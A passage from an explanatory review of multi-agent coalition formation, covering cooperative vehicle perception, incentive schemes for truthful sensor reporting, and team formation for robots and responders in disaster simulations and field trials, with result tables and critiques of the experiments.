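- a central program repeatedly picks the link that adds the most accuracy;
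- FullPerception, an earlier system, uses a roadside unit to decide who sends what to fill blind spots.

The accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system finds more objects with fewer false detections. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least the stated amount.

| Method | Accuracy, 30% overlap | Accuracy, 50% overlap | Data sent, megabits per second |
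|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.13 | 0.12 | not reported |
| Random links | 0.31 | 0.28 | 25.43 |
| Best links | 0.37 | 0.35 | 30.27 |
| FullPerception | 0.81 | 0.68 | 35.35 |
| SGCP | 0.85 | 0.84 | 22.33 |

SGCP was more accurate than FullPerception, needed no roadside equipment and sent 37% less data. Its accuracy advantage was small when a rough position was enough and larger when the bounding box had to fit closely, where extra points should help.

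But none of the alternatives shares only detection results, the baseline Zhang and colleagues use to define a group's value, so the experiment doesn't show how much the groups contributed. The researchers added shared results to FullPerception to make the comparison fair, but they don't mention doing the same for the two methods that pick links. That difference might explain much of those methods' low scores. They also didn't try other group sizes or a simpler rule, such as grouping the nearest vehicles.

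### Self-interest and honest reports

Zhang and colleagues use the language of game theory, but each of their vehicles follows a rule meant to raise a common total rather than pursuing its own interest as a rival company would. A vehicle's benefit is the best detection any vehicle has made in each square relevant to it, whether or not it contributes. The model does not count the burden of sending points or doing the leader's computing. If it did, an owner would do best to let other people's cars do the work, and if every owner reasoned this way, no groups would form.

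The model doesn't penalise false or withheld data either. For each square, the system keeps the result based on the most points, so a vehicle that exaggerated its point count could replace a good detection with a bad one.

The radios have a similar weakness. If a group counts any single report as a detection, one radio that always reports a detection will keep the whole group off the channel, and a competitor that wants the channel has a reason to send such false reports. Saad and colleagues assume that every radio reports truthfully, though they suggest that a group could expel a member that performs much worse than expected.

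*Constrained Bandwidth Allocation in Multi-Sensor Information Fusion* (Dash, Rogers and colleagues, 2005) uses payments to address the problem. The sensors have different owners, such as car drivers or the armed forces of several countries, and share a radio channel that can't carry all their data. A selfish owner's sensor might send nothing, to leave more room for the data the owner wants to receive.

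In their scheme, each sensor reports the accuracy of its data to a central office. The office chooses the transmissions that give the most information overall and charges each sensor according to how its presence affects the others. They prove that each sensor does best by reporting truthfully if the others do too, and that no sensor loses by taking part.

The proof assumes that each sensor benefits only from data about the area it can observe itself. Otherwise, another sensor's data could matter more to it than its own, and it might gain by misreporting its accuracy. A main reason vehicles in SGCP cooperate is to get data from beyond the range of their own sensors, so the guarantee wouldn't cover them. It also applies only to the stated accuracy, so a sensor could report its accuracy correctly and still send invented readings.

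### Tests on recorded road data

Saad and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues tested their groups only in simulation. Sarlak and colleagues used V2V4Real, a set of recordings from real vehicles. Their program chose two helpers from five candidates at each moment. Llama 3, a language model, then chose a driving action based on summaries of what the helpers saw.

| Way of choosing helpers | Correct action | Not cautious enough in critical situations |
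|---|---|---|
| Diversity and link quality | 48% | 52% |
| Random | 46% | 52% |
| Diversity only | 45% | 53% |

The full method scored two percentage points higher than choosing helpers at random and didn't make the decisions any safer. On OPV2V, a set of simulated scenes, it chose the correct action 10.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% when the helpers were chosen at random. A newer language model might make better use of good helpers.

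The tests count an action as "correct" if it matches the one based on all five vehicles' data, so the scores measure how well two helpers substitute for five, not whether the car would have avoided a crash. One program selects the helpers, so the vehicles don't choose their own groups. The recordings are fixed, so a bad choice of helpers can't change what happens next on the road.

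## Joint disaster response

Most of the models described so far assume that jobs wait until someone gets to them and that the set of agents stays the same. In a disaster, trapped people can survive only for a limited time, and a fire that one truck could put out now may need three trucks ten minutes later. Robots also break down, run out of power or lose radio contact. *Distributed Time-Varying Resource Allocation in Open Networks* (2026) describes wildfire and search missions in which robots come and go as they recharge or move in and out of range, and in which a robot's current position limits where it can go next.

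Disaster responders often belong to different organisations. *Large-scale, Dynamic and Distributed Coalition Formation with Spatial and Temporal Constraints* (Capezzuto, Tarapore and Ramchurn, 2021) gives the example of a collapsed building, where rescue robots may detect signs of life while firefighters dig and paramedics load the injured into ambulances.

In real-time runs of *FireGround* (2026), a benchmark for robots that fight house fires, the fire keeps spreading while the robot plans its next move. In the team version, the robots have to divide the fires among themselves and change the division as fires spread or teammates contain them.

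### Deadlines and travel

*Coalition Formation with Spatial and Temporal Constraints* (2010) introduced the model that much later work builds on. Each task has a location, a deadline and a workload, and each team reduces the workload at a rate that depends on its members. Agents need time to travel between tasks, and the aim is to finish as many tasks as possible before their deadlines.

Suppose a task needs 60 units of work within ten minutes, and each vehicle does 5 units a minute. One vehicle arrives after two minutes and can do 40 units before the deadline. If another arrives by the sixth minute, it can do the remaining 20 in time. If it arrives later, the task fails and both trips are wasted.

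The problem is NP-hard. The 2010 paper's fast methods completed 97% of the tasks on average with 20 agents and 300 tasks, but they relied on a central planner. Capezzuto and colleagues developed a version in which agents exchange messages instead. Each free agent offers to join a nearby, urgent task, and an agent acting for that task accepts the smallest team that can meet the deadline. This leaves more agents free for other tasks. Agents stay on a task until it is finished.

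The tests used up to 3,000 incidents from London Fire Brigade records and 150 fire engines, some of which were removed during each run to imitate losses. The method took about half a second, compared with seven seconds for a leading alternative, which sent about 42 times as many messages. Its median number of completed tasks was 3.79% higher, but the margin of error on one side was 42 percentage points. For both methods, the share of tasks completed fell rapidly as the number of incidents per engine rose.

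The records supplied the incidents' places and times, but the team values were random numbers, reduced at random for crowding and late work. Each task's deadline was the time firefighters had taken to arrive, not how long the fire could have waited. The test therefore measures how well the method handles a large problem, but provides little evidence about how many engines London should send to a fire.

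### Fires that grow

In *Controlling Growing Tasks with Heterogeneous Agents*, Parker and Gini give each task a natural growth rate that the agents' work counteracts, whereas in a model with deadlines, a task stays unchanged until it becomes impossible. If a task grows faster than the agents working on it can reduce it, they will never finish unless others join them.

Suppose a fire grows by 10% each minute, and each vehicle then puts out 4 units. A fire of more than 40 units grows by more than 4 units a minute, so one vehicle can't put it out. The limit is 80 units for two vehicles and 120 for three. If the fire starts at 50 units, one vehicle never puts it out, two take 11 minutes and three take 6.

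Now suppose there are two such fires, A and B, five minutes' drive apart. Three vehicles can start at either one.

| Plan | Fire A | Fire B |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles stay at A, one stays at B | out after 11 minutes | never out |
| All three go to A, then to B | out after 6 minutes | 143 units when they arrive, never out |
| Two go to A and one to B, then all three work at B | out after 11 minutes | out after 30 minutes |

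In the last plan, the single vehicle at B can't put out the fire alone, but it slows the fire's growth. The fire has reached 86 units when the other two vehicles arrive, which is too much for two vehicles but not for three. No fixed division of the vehicles puts out both fires.

Travel time matters more here than in the earlier models because the fires grow while agents drive to them. *Tasks with Cost Growing over Time and Agent Reallocation Delays* (Parker and Gini) studies such delays. *Lazy max-sum for allocation of tasks with growing costs* (Farinelli, 2018) describes a method for agents with different speeds and work rates that still works well when the model of the environment contains errors.

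### Stable partitions and lasting teams

Whether a partition is stable depends on the payoffs. Suppose the vehicles are rewarded for the fire they put out, and none would gain by moving while both fires are burning. When fire A goes out, the two vehicles there gain nothing by staying, so the partition is no longer stable. A team keeps its members over time either because conditions haven't changed or because the rules don't let anyone leave.

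Parker, Nunes and colleagues (2016), in *Exploiting Spatial Locality and Heterogeneity of Agents for Search and Rescue Teamwork*, tested whether lasting teams are good. The teams they call "stable" last only because agents can't leave, even when idle.

The tests used RoboCup Rescue, a disaster simulator from an annual international competition. Ambulances dig out civilians and take them to a refuge, fire trucks put out fires, and police clear blocked roads. Agents can detect only nearby tasks, and radio messages can get lost. The six city maps had 90 to 146 agents, 155 to 300 civilians and 736 to 1,618 buildings.

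Parker and colleagues compared three kinds of team:

- Fixed teams form at the start from agents that are near each other, with a limit of seven members, and never change.
- Changing teams form in the same way, but agents can transfer between them.
- Restricted teams also allow transfers, but never put fire trucks and ambulances in the same team. Police can join any team.

In all three, the agents mostly choose tasks within about 400 metres of the team's centre. To decide on transfers, each agent keeps a score from 0 to 100. The score rises by 4 for each time step the agent works, and falls by 1 when it is travelling to a task and by 2 when it is searching for one. A coordinating centre compares the average scores of each type of agent in different teams.

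Suppose the ambulances in one team score an average of 20 per time step, those in another average 60, and the trip between the teams takes four steps. Over the next ten steps, moving would yield 60 × 6 = 360 and staying would yield 20 × 10 = 200, so the centre transfers the lowest-scoring ambulance. If the trip took seven steps, moving would yield only 60 × 3 = 180, and the ambulance would stay.

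### What the city simulations found

Parker and colleagues also tested independent agents, which share information by radio but choose tasks separately, and two established methods. One was an auction, and the other was max-sum, in which agents pass messages to work out a joint assignment. The score combines the civilians' survival and health with the square root of the buildings' average condition. The table gives each method's average score over five runs, as a percentage of the maximum.

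| City | Independent | Fixed | Changing | Restricted | Auction | Max-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 31.4 | 29.0 | 35.5 | 40.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 |
| Eindhoven | 42.2 | 16.3 | 45.9 | 49.5 | 22.1 | 25.2 |
| Istanbul | 18.7 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 26.2 | 25.4 | 23.6 |
| Kobe | 46.5 | 56.1 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 45.4 | 50.0 |
| Mexico City | 73.3 | 70.5 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 37.4 | 46.2 |
| Paris | 12.3 | 21.4 | 26.8 | 30.8 | 13.1 | 12.7 |

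Teams that could change did better than fixed teams on all six maps, and restricted teams scored highest on every map. Fixed teams did worse than independent agents in Berlin, Eindhoven and Mexico City. In Eindhoven, 6% of the buildings escaped fire with fixed teams, compared with 38% with independent agents. Many fire trucks couldn't leave teams whose ambulances were working far from any fire.

Fixed teams had one clear success in Istanbul, where they saved 56% of the civilians, more than any other method. Restricted teams saved 47% and changing teams 44%. Parker and colleagues explain that when fire trucks stay with ambulances, they can hold off a fire long enough for the ambulances to dig people out. However, the fixed teams lost more buildings, which lowered their score.

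In Mexico City, which had the most agents, plenty of radio capacity and police close to the first fires, independent agents kept 98% of the buildings free of fire, compared with about 87% for all three kinds of team. The restricted teams' lead of 0.3 points over the other teams was smaller than the variation between runs.

The changing teams tended to reorganize until most had either fire trucks or ambulances but not both, which is how the restricted teams started. In Berlin, both methods ended with similar teams, but fires spread while the changing teams reorganized, and 45% of buildings escaped fire, compared with 60% for the restricted teams. Fire trucks and ambulances are needed in different places, while police help both by opening roads. A good mix here depends on where members need to be as well as what they can do.

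Parker and colleagues tried several size limits for the restricted teams. A limit of seven was best on four maps and nine on the other two. In Paris, the score was 19.4 with a limit of three, 30.8 with seven and 13.5 with eleven. Small teams struggled with tasks that needed several agents, and large ones left much of the city unexplored.

The results also depended on how far ahead the centre looked when it considered a transfer. When it looked only seven steps ahead, few trips seemed worthwhile, and the restricted teams in Berlin scored 28.3, about the same as fixed teams. When it looked 10 to 19 steps ahead, they scored about 40. In Paris, looking 19 steps ahead was worse than looking 16, because some tasks had disappeared by the time the agents arrived.

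These comparisons favour the restricted teams somewhat, because the researchers tested those teams' settings on the same six maps. Five runs is also few when the result depends on whether the agents contain one large fire. In Kobe, the independent agents scored 41, 44, 44, 47 and 57, and the best of these was about equal to the average for teams. Across the six maps, the changing teams' advantage over fixed teams was statistically significant, but their advantage over independent agents narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052).

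Agents in the experiment's fixed teams would often have gained by switching teams, so many of those teams were not stable in the game-theoretic sense during the run. The experiment is therefore not evidence against that kind of stability. Robots that re-form their teams when conditions change, as GRAPE's do, are closer to the experiment's changing teams.

### Teams that lend each other robots

Transfers in the city simulations depend on how busy the agents are. Karam and colleagues use a rule that compares what one team gains with what the other loses. It adapts the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule for when an animal should help a relative, with the importance of the two teams' missions in place of relatedness. Team A gives a robot to team B if

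(importance of B / importance of A) × B's gain > A's loss

With the fire formula and constants from earlier, three water robots put out 30% of a fire in one step. Team A has three water robots and a fire of 40 units. Team B has a sensing robot, no water robots and a fire of 100 units. If A sends one water robot to B, B puts out 11.3 units more in the next step and A puts out 3.6 units less. If the fires are equally important, the robot moves. It would still move if A's fire were three times as important as B's, but not if it were four times.

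By the same arithmetic, A should give away its other two water robots. B would gain 10.0 and 8.9 from them, and A would lose 4.0 and 4.5. This does no lasting harm in the model because a fire that nobody fights stays the same size. Real fires grow, and a rule for them would have to account for that. In the two-fire example, a fire left alone for 11 minutes became too big for all three vehicles.

The rule also tests each robot separately, so two teams may each send a robot when B needs only one. It does not account for travel. Karam and colleagues therefore define the best set of transfers as the one with the highest total one step ahead, after subtracting a penalty for travel. Finding it by checking every option took over an hour with seven teams and 21 robots.

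A neural network was trained on 14,400 smaller problems that had been solved exactly. Each team exchanges information only with its neighbours, and the network then proposes a destination for each robot. It agreed with the exact solution on 90.4% of decisions, but a rule that never moved any robot would have agreed on 82.3%, because the exact solution left most robots in place. When the exact solution moved a robot, the network chose the right destination 67% of the time. With 50 teams and 150 robots, it took less than 3 seconds per decision.

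In simulations with up to 20 teams, 34 of 36 runs cut the fire to 0.1% of its starting level and settled within 50 steps. The times from the five paired trials with physical robots show more clearly when lending helps. Both trials in a pair began with the same teams and fires.

| Pair | Time with lending | Time with fixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 2 | 53 seconds | 45 seconds |
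| 3 | 59 seconds | not finished after 205 seconds |
| 4 | 103 seconds | not finished after 227 seconds |
| 5 | 71 seconds | not finished after 223 seconds |

In pairs 3 to 5, one of the four starting teams had sensing robots but no water robots, so it could never put out its fire. Lending robots between teams corrected this. When the fixed teams could finish, lending reduced the steps spent fighting the fire but saved no time overall, because the robots had to drive between teams. The trials show that lending can repair a bad starting assignment, but they did not include a comparison with well-chosen fixed teams.

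### Carrying a casualty

A person and a robot can also share one task by taking turns. *Traversability-Aware Cooperative Path Planning for Human–UGV Casualty Evacuation* (Dalland, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) plans routes for two people and a ground vehicle bringing back a 100-kilogram casualty. The people can cross dense forest and water up to 1.2 metres deep, but they tire and slow down. The vehicle doesn't tire and can travel at 4 metres a second on a paved road, but it can't enter forest or water.

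The people walk to the casualty while the vehicle drives to a meeting point. On the way back, the casualty is transferred between the people and the vehicle at three places, and the planner chooses all three to make the whole trip as short as possible. In one case, the people carry the casualty through a short stretch that the vehicle can't cross, and the vehicle drives around to meet them.

Dalland and colleagues compared this with two simpler plans on simulated maps of one square kilometre. In one, the people carry the casualty all the way. In the other, they hand the casualty over at the nearest point the vehicle can reach.

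| Plan | Average time | Energy the people use |
|---|---|---|
| People only | baseline | baseline |
| Handover at the nearest point | 2.0% longer | 22.4% less |
| Planned handovers | 5.3% shorter | 17.8% less |

With the simple handover, adding a vehicle slowed the evacuation, mainly on maps where the vehicle had to take long detours. This team's value therefore depends on its plan as well as its members, so a table with one value per composition would not show the effect of the plan.

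The 5.3% gain is only about a minute and a half on a 30-minute evacuation, and the model doesn't appear to count the time needed to move the casualty between the people and the vehicle. Three handovers could easily take longer than the time saved. Dalland and colleagues expect larger savings on longer missions, where tiredness matters more. For a crew with several casualties to fetch, saving the people's energy might be worth a slightly slower first trip.

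### Who chooses the teams in the field

Parker and colleagues wrote in 2016 that human rescue teams work within established organisations and follow guidelines from agencies such as FEMA, the US federal emergency agency. They noted that robots in rescue operations were not autonomous. Much of a team's make-up would therefore come from the agencies' structures rather than from a calculation at the scene.

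The field cases described under human–robot teams fit this only partly. People steered the robots at the World Trade Center, but in the exercise at the US Army site, software picked the vehicles for each of the commander's orders. This was a simple form of automatic team selection, because the software matched vehicles to an order without comparing the values of different teams.

None of these accounts mentions a coalition algorithm. They cover only a few operations, all at least five years old, so agencies may have used one elsewhere or since.

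Some evidence supports leaving people in charge of the larger decisions. Dalland and colleagues cite a study of 16 search missions adapted from DARPA's underground challenge. When people set the robots' destinations and priorities and the robots drove themselves, the teams found more objects and covered more ground than fully autonomous robots did. They also cite research by Murphy and Burke in which teams with a better understanding of the situation were up to nine times as likely to find victims. In such an arrangement, a coalition algorithm could propose teams for a commander to approve. Parker and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, with people taking over the job that coordinating centres do in their simulation.

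### What the models leave out

Joint response depends on who may give orders to whom. Most coalition models allow any set of agents to form a team, but a fire officer may have no authority over a police drone or a volunteer medic. A planner could rule out teams without an agreed commander, which would also leave fewer teams to compare. The cross-sector model adds a government's legal powers to the total as a resource, but those powers also determine what the other members are allowed to do, which a sum can't represent.

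Equipment from different agencies may not work together. A drone adds nothing to another agency's ground vehicle if the vehicle's operator can't receive its video, so planners may have to treat drones from two agencies as two types. Suppose three agencies each bring two drones, two vehicles and two medics. If machines and people of the same kind are interchangeable, there are 343 possible team compositions, including the empty one. If planners have to count each agency's separately, there are 19,683. A shared radio standard would therefore make planning easier and also raise the value of mixed teams.

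Liability can stop an agency from joining a team even when the team would produce a net gain. Suppose a joint team adds 100 to the benefit of a rescue, with 30 going to the agency that lends the vehicle and 70 to its partner. One mission in 100 ends in an accident that costs the lender 5,000. The lender's expected loss of 50 exceeds its share of the benefit, so it refuses, although the team would produce a net gain of 50. If the agencies had agreed beforehand to split the cost of accidents equally, the lender would expect to gain 5 and its partner 45.

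The agencies also have unequal stakes, because a town's fire service answers to the people whose houses are burning and a neighbouring service that sends help does not. Karam and colleagues' rule needs a number for the importance of each team's mission, which the designer supplies in their tests. If each agency reported its own number, it could keep its robots by exaggerating. In the example with fires of 40 and 100 units, team A can keep all three water robots by rating its own fire four times as important as B's. An authority above both agencies could set the numbers, but then the agencies would no longer be choosing their own teams.
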